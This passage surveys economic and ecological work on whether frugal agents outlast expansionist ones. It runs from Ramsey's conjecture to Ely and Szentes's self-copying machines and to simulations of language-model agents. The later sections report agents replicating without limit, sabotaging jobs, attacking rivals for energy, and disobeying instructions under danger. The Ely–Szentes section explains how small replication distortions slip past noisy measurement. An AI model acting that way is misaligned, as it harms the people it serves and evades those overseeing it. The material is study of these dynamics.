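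His argument covered only an equilibrium in which nobody's position changes. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the conjecture for that case under the added assumption that no household can borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and the others consume exactly their wages. In Truman Bewley's 1982 version, households can borrow, and after some finite time everyone except the most patient consumes nothing.

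*On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that Becker's economy reaches its long-run equilibrium. A proof that the equilibrium exists would not establish this. The model uses continuous time, as in Ramsey's original paper. From any starting distribution of wealth, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, and capital, wages and the return on capital then settle at their steady-state values. The proof assumes that households live forever, foresee all future prices correctly and are too small to influence them, and that one household is more patient than all the others.

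### How saving lowers the return

The return on capital plays the part of the resource level. To see how an owner responds to it, suppose that utility is logarithmic, so an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c to someone who already consumes c. Saving a unit for a year earns the return r. Against that, the owner dislikes waiting, at the rate of time preference ρ, and extra consumption will be worth less if the owner is richer by then. The owner's plan balances these when r equals ρ plus the growth rate of consumption, so

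growth rate of consumption = r − ρ

At a return of 3 per cent, an owner with a time preference of 2 per cent increases consumption by 1 per cent a year, and one with a time preference of 5 per cent reduces it by 2 per cent a year. If they have no wages, each spends a share of its wealth equal to its time preference every year, and its wealth changes at the same rate as its consumption. If both start with 100, the first has about 165 after fifty years and 272 after a hundred, while the second has about 37 and then 14.

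The counterpart of R* is the break-even return, at which an owner's wealth holds steady. For these owners, it equals their rate of time preference. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) explains that if the actual return never changed, wealth would grow without limit for every owner whose break-even return was below it and dwindle to nothing for every owner whose break-even return was above it.

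In most economies the return falls as capital accumulates, because each additional unit adds less to output than the one before. The patient owner keeps accumulating until the return has fallen to 2 per cent, when the other owner is losing 3 per cent of its wealth a year. The invasion argument also applies here. An economy in which every owner has a time preference of 5 per cent would settle at a return of 5 per cent, and a newcomer with a time preference of 2 per cent could then double its wealth about every 23 years.

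The table gives the steady state of an invented two-household economy, with and without a patient household, to show what happens to wages. Output is the square root of the capital stock, capital wears out at 8 per cent a year, and both households do the same amount of work.

| | Both households at 5% | One at 2%, one at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 14.8 | 25 |
| Return after wear | 5% | 2% |
| Wage of each household | 0.96 | 1.25 |
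| Consumption of the patient household | – | 1.75 |
| Consumption of an impatient household | 1.33 | 1.25 |

The impatient household ends up with no capital but consumes only slightly less than before, because a larger capital stock raises wages. A displaced owner who can work therefore benefits from capital that someone else has accumulated. A displaced species of algae gets no such benefit from the winner's success, and neither does an owner whose only income is the return on its capital.

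Displacement is also partly voluntary, because the impatient household chose to consume more in earlier years. Mitra and Sorger proved that every equilibrium in their model is efficient, meaning that no other path of saving would raise society's consumption at some times without lowering it at others. Hayashi objects that this is little comfort if the "household" is a family line, since nobody chooses which generation to be born into.

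### Why the frugal owner is the one that reinvests

All owners in these models earn the same return, so an owner can have a lower break-even return only by spending a smaller share of their wealth. The frugal owner is therefore also the one who reinvests more. This counts against the hopeful lesson that frugal agents outcompete expansionist ones, which treats the two as rivals. With logarithmic utility, the gap between two owners' growth rates equals the difference between their time preferences, whatever the return, so the more patient owner gains on the other from the start.

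An early leader can lose if owners also differ in how willing they are to let consumption change over time. If an extra unit of consumption is worth c to the power −α, instead of 1/c, when consumption is c, then consumption grows at (r − ρ)/α. Suppose owner A has a time preference of 2 per cent and α = 2, and owner B has a time preference of 3 per cent and α = 1. At a return of 10 per cent, A's consumption grows by 4 per cent a year and B's by 7 per cent. At a return of 4 per cent, both grow equally fast, and below that A's grows faster. B is therefore an opportunist and A a gleaner, and A eventually owns everything.

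But A wins by saving more than B when returns are low, not by being modest. With no wages and a constant return of 3 per cent, A would spend 2.5 per cent of its wealth a year and B would spend 3 per cent.

If owners differed in running costs such as wear, a frugal owner could outlast one who is more willing to save. In Mitra and Sorger's steady state, the rent that capital earns before wear equals the most patient household's time preference plus a depreciation rate that is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that one owner has a time preference of 2 per cent and equipment that loses 10 per cent of its value a year, while another has a time preference of 4 per cent and equipment that loses 5 per cent. They break even at rents of 12 and 9 per cent, so the less patient owner wins. This result holds only if the patient owner can neither buy the more durable equipment nor lend to the firm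 that has it, and in an open capital market it could probably do both.

### Owners who want only so much

The two classes in Ramsey's original conjecture differ from those in the later proofs. He assumed that some finite income gives a family the greatest conceivable utility, which he called bliss. His thrifty families are therefore satiable, and any number of them can last.

In his equilibrium, families with a time preference below the return on capital must be at bliss, since otherwise they would still be saving, and all the others must be at subsistence. For example, if bliss takes an income of 10 and subsistence takes 1, an economy where 30 families out of 100 are patient enough to reach bliss must have a national income of 30 × 10 + 70 × 1 = 370. The return and the capital stock adjust until national income equals the total implied by the number of patient families.

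The return can then stay well above the thrifty families' rate of time preference, because they have stopped saving. But a single insatiable family would keep accumulating capital until the return fell to its own rate of time preference. Satiable families more patient than this one would stay at bliss, though they would need more capital to draw the same income, while less patient ones would fall to subsistence. Capped agents in the chemostat equations have similar outcomes.

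Ramsey's families limit their spending, but they hold however much capital that spending requires. An owner with a limit on its wealth is more exposed. Suppose an owner wants to hold 100 and no more, has no wage, spends 3 a year and earns a return of 2 per cent. Its wealth W changes at the rate

dW/dt = 0.02W − 3

An owner with wealth of 100 that earns a 2 per cent return and spends 3 a year loses 1 in the first year. Half its wealth is gone after about 35 years and the rest after about 55. An owner that starts with the same wealth but spends 1.5 a year earns more than it needs and can give the surplus away indefinitely. Both want the same amount of wealth, but the first needs a 3 per cent return to break even, which is above the market return, while the second needs only 1.5 per cent.

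The second owner is safe only while the return stays above 1.5 per cent. If an unbounded owner with a time preference of 1 per cent arrives and accumulates until the return falls to 1 per cent, the second owner, which holds 100, earns 1, spends 1.5 and runs out in about 110 years. It would need at least 150 to sustain its spending, but its ceiling prevents that. Limited wants are therefore much more dangerous to an owner when they limit its reserves than when they limit only its spending.

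Fixed spending also makes size an advantage. An owner that spends 3 a year needs a return of 3 per cent to break even with wealth of 100, 1 per cent with 300, and 6 per cent with 50. Its losses therefore speed up as its wealth shrinks. A proportional spender declines at a steady rate, and two proportional spenders can be ranked by their break-even returns without knowing how rich they are. Among owners with fixed needs, survival can depend on the initial distribution of wealth.

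### Where the single winner disappears

#### Time in steps

Mitra and Sorger's result depends on continuous time. Most economists who worked on the problem after Becker used models in which production and payment happen once per period, and in those models the conjecture about long-run ownership fails without further assumptions. Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that each impatient household must run out of capital repeatedly but may rebuild its holdings in between. In an example by Michael Stern, impatient households' wealth never settles at zero. Becker and co-authors later constructed an economy in which even the most patient household repeatedly has no capital.

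This is possible because capital and wages can keep fluctuating. An impatient household will still save in one period if it expects low wages or high returns in the next. The total stock of capital can follow cycles or behave chaotically, and some of these equilibria are inefficient.

*Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes several attempts to find conditions under which the capital stock settles down. One has firms pay wages before production instead of after. Another, by Becker and co-authors in 2014, requires the maximum income any household can have to rise with the capital stock, a weaker condition than the earlier one that total capital income must rise with it. The single-owner result is therefore less robust than its long history suggests, but it fails because of fluctuations, which don't particularly help owners with modest wants.

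#### Patience that changes with wealth

Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey avoided the single-owner outcome in a different way, by assuming that people grow more impatient as they become better off. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) describe how people with identical preferences but unequal starting wealth then move toward the same level of wealth, because the poorer ones behave patiently and accumulate capital while the richer ones run theirs down.

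People with different preferences can coexist for the same reason. Suppose one owner's time preference is 1 per cent plus half a percentage point for each unit it consumes, and another's is 2 per cent plus the same increment. At a return of 4 per cent, the first owner's consumption settles at 6 and the second's at 4, and both last. The increment works like the crowding term in the chemostat models, because each owner's break-even return rises as the owner grows.

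Andolfatto and Redekop doubt that people behave like this, because they see no tendency for the wealthy to accumulate less as they grow wealthier. Hayashi cites several studies that link patience to wealth or social position, and a long-standing observation that the rich are more patient. Models based on that observation tend to have unstable steady states. In his own model, households can pay to become more patient, for example through education. Those that start with enough patience and capital invest in more of both and grow. The others stop investing, lose what patience they had and eventually perish, so the model again produces Ramsey's two classes. A small initial advantage can therefore become a large one if owners can change their own time preference.

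Andolfatto and Redekop modelled people whose patience is fixed for life. A constant fraction of them dies each year, and each heir inherits the family's wealth but draws a new level of patience at random. A patient accumulator is eventually followed by someone who spends the fortune, so wealth stays spread across many families. The risk of death also discourages saving, because people in the model do not value their heirs' consumption. With a 2 per cent annual risk of death, someone whose time preference is 2 per cent needs a return of about 4 per cent to break even. Neither effect would apply to an owner that never dies, and the first would not apply to one whose successors all inherit its exact preferences.

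#### Public ownership

Ownership rules can also stop one owner from taking everything. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) compares two economies that run on an exhaustible resource such as oil. In the first, people can buy and sell the deposits. In the second, the government holds the deposits in trust, shares the income equally and lets people vote each period on how much to extract.

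Under private ownership, only the most patient people receive any income from capital or the resource in the long run, and they set the pace of extraction. If they value next year's utility at 98 per cent of this year's, the economy eventually uses up 2 per cent of the remaining deposit each year. Under public ownership, the median voter sets the pace instead. If the median voter values next year's utility at 95 per cent of this year's, extraction runs at 5 per cent. After fifty years at these rates, 36 per cent of the deposit would remain in the first economy and 8 per cent in the second.

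Public ownership protects impatient people's incomes because they cannot sell their share of the deposit or consume it in advance. But it also leads to faster depletion and slower growth, unless the most patient people are a majority. Borissov and Pakhnin add that high inequality under private ownership could reduce growth by causing unrest, which might make the public economy grow faster. A suitable tax on capital income could give the private economy both less inequality and faster growth than the public one. Whether the owner with the lowest break-even return takes all the resource income depends on whether the others can sell their claims to it.

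#### Accuracy of belief

The models so far assume that every owner foresees prices correctly. When owners disagree about an uncertain future, those with worse forecasts lose money to those with better ones. In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed how to measure these losses on the same scale as impatience. Their result applies to an economy of limited total size where people can trade claims on every possible event.

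Suppose the owners trade on the toss of a fair coin once a year, and one of them is convinced that heads has a probability of 60 per cent. The penalty for this mistake is its relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a belief is from the truth:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02

This adds about 2 percentage points to the owner's effective time preference. If its actual rate is 2 per cent, it loses in the long run to an owner with correct beliefs and a rate of 3 per cent. Attitudes to risk do not affect which of them survives.

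Here, a more patient owner can lose to a better forecaster, but nothing in the argument links good forecasts to limited wants. The result also depends on people being able to trade on every event. When they cannot, an owner who is too optimistic about returns may save so much that it drives out owners who judge returns correctly.

### Machines that make machines

In the models above, the owners of capital decide what to do with its income. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let software make part of that decision. In their economy, hardware and a fixed supply of electricity produce output that can be consumed by people or used as new hardware. A machine is one unit of hardware with its software. The software has a single parameter, h, the number of units of output that go into new machines before any goes to consumption. Each new machine gets a copy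 of the same software.

People still decide how much electricity a machine receives and can unplug it, but they cannot change its code. Hardware lasts one round of production, so a machine with h = 1 replaces itself and uses the rest of its output for people. A machine with h = 1.1 makes a tenth more copies than it needs to replace itself. Ely and Szentes suppose that such machines appear through small copying errors and ask whether the market keeps them from spreading.

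For example, suppose a machine that receives e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and the total electricity supply is 1 unit. People consume the most when there is one machine. It produces 2 units of output, of which 1 replaces the machine and 1 goes to consumption. The largest stock that can sustain itself is three machines. Each receives a third of a unit of electricity and produces just enough to replace itself, so nothing is left for people to consume.

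#### What transparency does

If buyers can read a machine's code perfectly, they can pay different prices for different machines. In the example, electricity costs 1 per unit. Suppose buyers pay nothing for machines with h above 1. A firm running a machine with h = 1.1 gets 0.9 from selling consumption goods and nothing for the copies, so it cannot cover its electricity bill of 1. The firm leaves the machine unplugged, and the machine stops spreading.

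Perfect transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Ely and Szentes also describe prices at which every kind of machine costs the same and all markets still clear. Firms then have no reason to give the faulty machine less electricity, and it multiplies.

If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, prices must be equal. The machine with h = 1.1 then gets as much electricity as the others and grows by 10 per cent a round. If it started as one in a million, it would equal the original machines in number after about 145 rounds. The efficient economy is therefore unstable, and the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines produce only machines.

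The main theorem concerns the case in between, where buyers see a noisy measure of how many copies a machine made. Ely and Szentes find that any imperfection, however small, leads to the same stable outcome as complete ignorance. Their proof makes the worst assumption for the faulty machine, that buyers destroy all its offspring whenever the measurement falls outside the range that a normal machine could produce. The growth factor per round is then at least

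h × (probability that the measurement looks normal)

Suppose the measurement error is never more than 0.1 in either direction, and its probability density falls steadily as the error gets larger, reaching zero at the limits.

| Extra copies per round | Chance that the measurement exposes it | Growth factor, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 1.004 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
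| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Large distortions may not spread because they are caught too often. But halving a distortion halves the number of extra copies and cuts the chance of exposure to a quarter, so a small enough distortion always gains more than it loses, however good the measurement is.

#### How much the theorem shows

The theorem shows which equilibrium is stable but not how long the change takes, and the example suggests that the speed depends heavily on measurement accuracy. At a growth factor of 1.005, a machine that starts as one in a million needs about 2,800 rounds to catch up with the originals. If measurement were ten times as accurate, the best distortion in the formula would be a hundredth as large, and catching up could take about 276,000 rounds. These figures assume the worst case for the machine, so it might spread faster, but people would also have time to notice falling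 consumption and respond.

The result also depends on the distribution of the measurement error. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous probability density, so errors near the limit are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1 per cent extra copies would be exposed 5 per cent of the time, and the formula would give a growth factor of only 0.96. The proof that the efficient economy is unstable would then no longer hold.

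Buyers in the model also accept any measurement that a normal machine could have produced as proof that the machine is normal. A buyer who allowed for rare faults would pay less for machines with suspiciously high readings, and one who kept records across generations could detect a small excess that no single reading reveals. The theorem still shows that prices based on one noisy reading can fail, even when the readings are very accurate.

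#### What happens to the restrained machines

Machines with h = 1 are restrained by something like a ceiling, since each makes one copy and then works for people. They are as frugal as the machines that displace their output. In the example, both kinds need a third of a unit of electricity to replace themselves, so they differ only in what they do with the surplus.

Suppose firms can't tell restrained machines from unrestrained ones and divide the electricity equally. The restrained machines stay at 1 unit of hardware while the unrestrained ones multiply. Each restrained machine produces a whole unit for people at the start, a third of a unit when total hardware reaches 2 units, and nothing at 3 units. At that point restrained machines make up a third of the stock and replace themselves every round, so they have survived by the standard of the ecological models. But they can serve people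 only with electricity beyond what they need to break even, and the unrestrained machines have used all of that surplus to multiply.

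## Simulations with software agents and language models

Ely and Szentes's model is purely mathematical, but other researchers have run working programs in small shared economies and observed which ones lasted. To test whether frugal, bounded agents outcompete expansionist ones, such an economy would need a resource that the agents can deplete, a way for them to turn gains into growth, and a mix of agents that want a limited amount and agents that don't. No experiment so far has all three, but several show how thrift affects survival or what selection favours once programs can copy themselves.

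### Language models that pay for every token

Hansen and colleagues simulated an energy economy in which five language models each start with a reserve of energy and run for 30 simulated days. Every day the agents recommend actions to one another, then each chooses to attempt a job, give energy away or do nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. Agents that correctly answer the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops, and only a donation can restart it.

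Each call to a model costs

energy = 0.015 × (number of tokens) × √(model size)

where size is roughly the number of parameters in billions. A model of size 4 therefore pays 0.03 units per token, and a model of size 9 pays 0.045.

The table gives averages over five runs of the competitive condition. The ratio is energy earned divided by energy spent, so an agent with a ratio of at least 1 replaces the energy it uses. The baseline has 12 new jobs a day and the scarcity variant has 6. In the variant without the size penalty, all five models stayed active throughout.

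| Model | Days active, 12 jobs | Ratio, 12 jobs | Days active, 6 jobs | Ratio, 6 jobs | Ratio, no size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 1.39 | 30 | 1.48 | 2.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 1.13 | 30 | 1.16 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 1.42 | 30 | 1.29 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 9.2 | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 7.2 | 0.46 | 1.51 |

The larger models earned about as much as the small ones. Multiplying each baseline ratio by average daily spending gives roughly 170 to 180 units a day for the two larger models and 120 to 200 for the other three. The larger models failed because they spent 330 and 451 units a day, while the small ones spent between 104 and 140. The larger models' higher price per token explains part of this gap, but the small models spent less largely because they wrote less. At these prices, the largest model must have generated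 about 10,000 tokens a day and the small ones 3,500 to 4,700. Hansen and colleagues suggest that training on longer chains of reasoning may lead larger models to write more.

The variant without the size penalty charged every model the same price for tokens, but it also made tokens cheaper for all of them, so the larger models' survival there may not show that equal prices are enough. The common price was 0.015, half of what the small models had paid and a third of what the largest had paid. If all five had paid 0.03, a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the larger two would have spent about 230 and 300 units a day and earned no more than about 200 and 230. They would probably still have run out, only more slowly.

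Halving the number of jobs made little difference to the small models. The 8-billion model survived for less time and the 9-billion model for slightly more, but the runs varied so much that neither change means much. One likely reason is that five agents, each taking at most one job a day, can't exhaust even six jobs. New jobs also arrive every morning, whatever the agents did the day before. The supply therefore never falls to the level the R* rule describes, where only the thriftiest agents can survive.

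The agents competed mainly when several chose the same question, which happened about 13 times in a 30-day run with 12 jobs and 17 times with 6. The larger models might well have failed even without rivals, but Hansen and colleagues did not test this by running each model alone. They also did not cut the supply far enough to find any small model's break-even level, so the results provide no basis for ranking the three survivors.

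How much an agent needed also depended on the rules. When Hansen and colleagues removed the daily round of recommendations, average survival rose from 14.0 to 27.2 days for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2 to 15.6 days for the 9-billion-parameter model. The recommendations had helped agents avoid choosing the same job, but they used up tokens, especially for the models that wrote the most.

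Neither the competitive condition nor a separate cooperative condition set a limit on wants. In the cooperative condition, every agent had to maximise the group's total energy, and Gemma4-E4B spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations. Its ratio dropped from 1.39 to 0.71, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Almost all donations went to the two larger models, which lasted 19.2 and 10.4 days.

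Gemma's price per token stayed the same, but Gemma had to earn more to cover what it gave away. The experiment does not show how a generous agent would fare against a self-interested one, because all five agents in each run shared the same aim.

In another variant, an agent could sabotage a job by using 10 units of energy and its turn for the day to make the job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only the 8-billion model did this, four times across all the runs. An agent that sabotaged a job lost its chance to earn that day, so agents that could sabotage and work at the same time might do it more often.

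### Agents that can multiply and fight

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let language model agents copy themselves and kill rivals, which agents in the energy economy cannot do. They based their simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which agents following simple rules compete for resources on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one step, 1 to stay put, and 150 to copy itself. It gains 50 from a food source and dies when its energy runs out. The prompts included these rules but no goal.

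In the first experiment on reproduction, with sharing and attacks switched off, food was abundant and the population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. Most agents copied themselves soon after they had enough reserves to do so, while some built up larger reserves first. Masumori and Ikegami used only one model, GPT-4o-mini, because unlimited growth made the agents too expensive to run. They take the result as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt listed reproduction among a handful of available actions, and a model might choose it for that reason alone. Still, nothing in the result suggests that language models stop expanding by default once they have enough.

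A later experiment capped the population at 60 and ran for 1,000 steps. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the food once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its cap. GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though they had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami call the GPT-4.1-mini agents' behavior "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough. It is the closest behavior to that of a satiable agent in these experiments.

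But the experimenters imposed the cap. GPT-4.1-mini had also tried to reproduce often and shared very little, so it may have stopped because it could not grow, not because it had enough. Lifting the cap and seeing whether it started multiplying again would test this. The study also reports no contest between the sedentary model and the more mobile one. A sedentary agent would have had one advantage in such a contest, because staying put uses half as much energy as moving, which can reduce the amount an agent needs.

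To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials, in which case a single trial could change a result by 17 points.

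The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 per cent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop points to a genuine survival instinct behind its attacks when that sentence was absent. An equally good explanation is that the model's behaviour depends heavily on how it interprets the scenario.

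These trials don't test the effect of thrift, because no agent can replace the energy it loses when there is no food. An agent that stays still survives about 20 steps, and the quickest way to survive longer is to take its neighbour's energy. The R* rule assumes that competitors don't interfere with each other, and the trials show that some models will break this condition when supplies fail. An agent that can break even at a low resource level would then also need some way to defend what it holds.

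### What selection favours when programs copy themselves

In both experiments, researchers chose the competing models in advance. In evolutionary simulations, copying errors produce new kinds of agent, and competition determines which ones spread.

An early example is Tierra, a virtual computer inhabited by small programs that copy themselves. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as the material they compete for. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the system divides processor time evenly and that a "reaper" frees memory by removing the oldest programs or those that make the most errors.

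Ray's first program in Tierra had 80 instructions and needed 839 processor cycles to copy itself. In runs whose settings favoured small programs, evolution produced one with 22 instructions that needed only 146. Given equal processor time, the smaller program makes 5.75 copies for every one the original makes. The most frugal programs were also the most expansionist, because programs that needed fewer cycles per copy multiplied faster. There was therefore no trade-off that would let a slow, frugal program overtake a fast, wasteful one.

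They also faced parasites, which evolved to exploit other programs for information or processor time. Hyper-parasites then evolved that used the parasites to reproduce and drove them extinct. Later communities included programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats then invaded those groups. A program's efficiency when alone would poorly predict the outcome of such contests, much as measuring the growth of two species of algae separately is misleading when one poisons the other.

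*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated evolution in populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid of about a million cells. A small neural network controls each agent, and the agent's offspring receive a copy with random changes. The agents have no reward or assigned goal. They need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies, and must collect enough spare biomass to give some to each child. The total amount of biomass never changes.

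Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that agents that are better at gathering resources reproduce more, so their traits spread. In one world, agents kept wandering from the sea onto a beach, where they died of thirst and left their biomass behind. Without a sense of direction, none could reliably return to the water. In a typical run, the sea slowly lost its biomass to the land and the whole population died out.

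When Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass, some lineages evolved to travel inland and back to collect the stranded biomass. In one run they cleared the beach by about step 200,000. This happened in every run on the three largest grids but less reliably on small ones. It illustrates the problem a capped agent creates by leaving half the supply unused, since any lineage that becomes able to reach a large untouched stock benefits from it.

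Another comparison gave some populations sight and left others blind. On a medium-sized grid of 512 by 512 cells, the results averaged over four runs of each were:

| | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of all biomass held by agents | 37% | 19% |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |

The sighted agents wasted less effort on movement, which allowed them to sustain a larger population. They left 63 per cent of the biomass free, compared with 81 per cent for the blind agents. If free biomass were the only limiting resource and every agent had equal access to it, the R* rule would predict that sighted agents would displace blind ones. Bejjani and colleagues kept the two kinds in separate worlds, so the comparison does not test that prediction. The agents also need energy and water, and they can kill one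 another.

Where attacks are deadly and take little effort, selection favours lineages that are good at killing as well as gathering. In a simulation on a smaller grid, Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from each attack, so that one blow no longer killed. Agents then attacked less and foraged more, and the population grew and held more of the biomass.

The population soon approached a limit set by the resources. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, runs that started with 128 agents reached an average peak of 3,178, and runs that started with 8,192 reached 4,026. A starting population 64 times as large raised the peak by only about a quarter. The limit did not come from restraint, because nothing caps the number of an agent's descendants, although its stomach has a fixed capacity.

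Tierra and the large-scale simulation also make it hard for a satiable lineage to evolve. The reaper removes old programs in Tierra, and agents in the large-scale simulation die of old age. An agent that stopped reproducing once it had enough would end its own line, however little it needed. A satiable lineage would have to replace its losses and then stop reproducing, so its members would need some way to know how many of them there were.

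*The Hunger Games* (2015), an evolutionary study, looks more favourable to restraint. Its simulated agents search a flat map for patches of food, and their evolved strategies range from frugal to greedy. The study calls an agent frugal if it keeps the local food from disappearing by moving away, whatever its break-even level. Any of the strategies could last when one population had the map to itself. In tournaments between separately evolved groups, the group that consistently dominated timed its departures precisely and exploited food without using it up completely.

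Restraint can help in this way if food grows back from what remains, because stripping a patch destroys future harvests. But in a chemostat, fresh nutrient arrives even after the competitors have used nearly everything. Servers and electricity are closer to the chemostat, since using a processor fully today does not stop it from running tomorrow. The winning foragers also limited how much they took from each patch, but not their total consumption. They still outcompeted the other groups, so they are better described as prudent expansionists than as agents with limited wants.

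### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers posted since October 2025 found no experiment that puts satiable and expansionist agents into one shared economy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes economic simulations with language models as generally small and tightly constrained, often with just two agents and fixed rules of interaction, which may partly explain the lack of such experiments.

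Several recent experiments come close to testing frugal agents against expansionist ones. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had language models bid for shares of a resource with fixed capacity, but all the models aimed to maximise their own net benefit. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares how four language-model agents use a shared energy system with two computed benchmarks. In one, a planner counts the benefit to all four agents, and in the other, each agent counts only its own. How much each agent wants is the same in both benchmarks.

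*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changes the agents' stated goals directly. The agents share a limited resource, and excessive total demand triggers throttling. One version of the prompt prioritizes the quality of the agent's own task, another prioritizes avoiding throttling, and a third sets no priority. This tests how much weight agents give to avoiding overload, but an agent in any version might still seek as much of the resource as the system can safely supply.

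An experimenter could get closer by modifying the energy economy of Hansen and colleagues. Unanswered jobs would stay in a shared queue for some days while new ones arrived at a steady rate. A longer queue would let an agent find a suitable job with fewer tokens. An agent's break-even level would be the queue length at which it gained exactly as much energy as it used, like the number of waiting passengers in the taxi example. Agents could use surplus energy to copy themselves, and a fixed share of all copies would expire each day.

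Every agent would use the same language model, so that differences in ability did not affect the result. The experimenter would vary two things independently: the price per token (low or high), which determines how much an agent needs, and whether its goal has a ceiling, which determines how much it tries to acquire. The ceiling would apply to all copies of an agent combined, and once they reached it, they would take only enough jobs to maintain themselves. The experimenter would run each of the four types alone to find its break-even level, and could then forecast the contests between them before starting them, as ecologists do with bacteria.

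The decisive test is between capped agents with a low break-even resource level and uncapped agents with a high one. The equations for a capped agent predict that both types will persist and that the uncapped agents will take nearly everything the capped agents leave. The hopeful lesson that frugal agents outcompete expansionist ones implies instead that the uncapped agents should disappear. If the break-even levels are reversed, the capped agents should disappear. If both types have the same low break-even level, the capped agents should only just persist, and bad luck could eliminate them.

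The ceiling has to be low enough for the frugal agents to reach it. Otherwise they would drive out those that use more resources, and an experimenter could mistake this for evidence that modesty is an advantage. The runs also have to be long enough, because at rates like those in the worked example with two agents, a 30-day run would end soon after one agent overtook the other.

Making the agents keep their assigned goals may be harder. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a theory that assumes a population with a range of goals. Every population of language models in the test either ignored the differences in goals, pushed them to an extreme or lost them. Changes in incentives also tended to have no effect or to switch the whole population to another pattern. Agents whose prompts set a ceiling might therefore all behave as if they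 had none.

Danger can also make agents less likely to follow instructions. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, GPT-4o always obeyed if the path was safe, but in only a third of trials if it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1 always obeyed in both cases. An agent close to running out of energy might likewise build up a reserve above its ceiling.

The experimenter could separate the two problems by adding a group whose ceiling the software enforces. If this group matched the forecast and the group with a prompted ceiling did not, the mismatch would probably come from agents not obeying the prompt rather than from the equations. In further runs, the experimenter could let an occasional copy lose its ceiling and measure how quickly its unlimited descendants spread. The whole test in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* cost $138.76,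 so a small study of this kind need not be expensive.

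## Does the result carry over to advanced AI agents?

Nobody has tested the hopeful lesson directly on software, so its plausibility depends on whether a world of advanced AI agents would meet the assumptions of the ecological rule. The inference has six premises:

1. The supply of the limiting resource, such as electricity or computing power, stops growing.
2. Agents affect one another only by using up that resource.
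3. Each agent loses a steady share of its stock.
4. Thrift and speed trade off, so the agents that grow fastest in times of plenty need the most in times of scarcity.
5. Agents keep the traits they start with.
6. The competition reaches equilibrium before anything else decides it.

Even if all six premises were true, they would not establish the hopeful conclusion that frugal agents with limited wants will displace expansionist ones, because a frugal agent that stops acquiring resources at a fixed amount leaves the rest for an expansionist. The premises still matter because they determine whether frugality protects an agent at all.

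### While the supply is growing

If the supply keeps growing, an agent must replace its losses and also grow as fast as the supply to keep its share. Growth in supply therefore favours faster-growing agents in the same way that a higher loss rate does.

If we take the unit of time in the worked example to be a year, both agents lose a tenth of their stock per year, and their growth curves cross at a growth rate of 0.44 per year. The frugal agent therefore gains share if the supply grows by less than about 0.34 per year, and the expansionist gains share if it grows faster.

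In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI could change the incentives for conflict, the technology researcher Eric Drexler gives 3.5 per cent a year as the typical rate of global economic growth. At that rate the frugal agent would win comfortably. Drexler also considers a thousandfold expansion of resources. If that expansion took fifty years, the continuous growth rate would be about 0.14 a year, and the frugal agent would still win. If it took twenty years, the rate would be about 0.345 a year, just enough for the expansionist to win.

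Losing share is also milder than exclusion. If the supply grows at a rate of 0.2, the resource settles at 1.5 units. The frugal agent then grows as fast as the supply, while the expansionist grows only about 3 per cent a year after losses. The expansionist's share shrinks towards zero, but its holdings keep increasing.

The premise of a fixed supply is more plausible for the distant future than for the years in which people decide who owns the first advanced agents. Energy and materials on one planet are limited, so their supply may well stop growing eventually. But agents might expand into space, and better chips get more computation from the same electricity.

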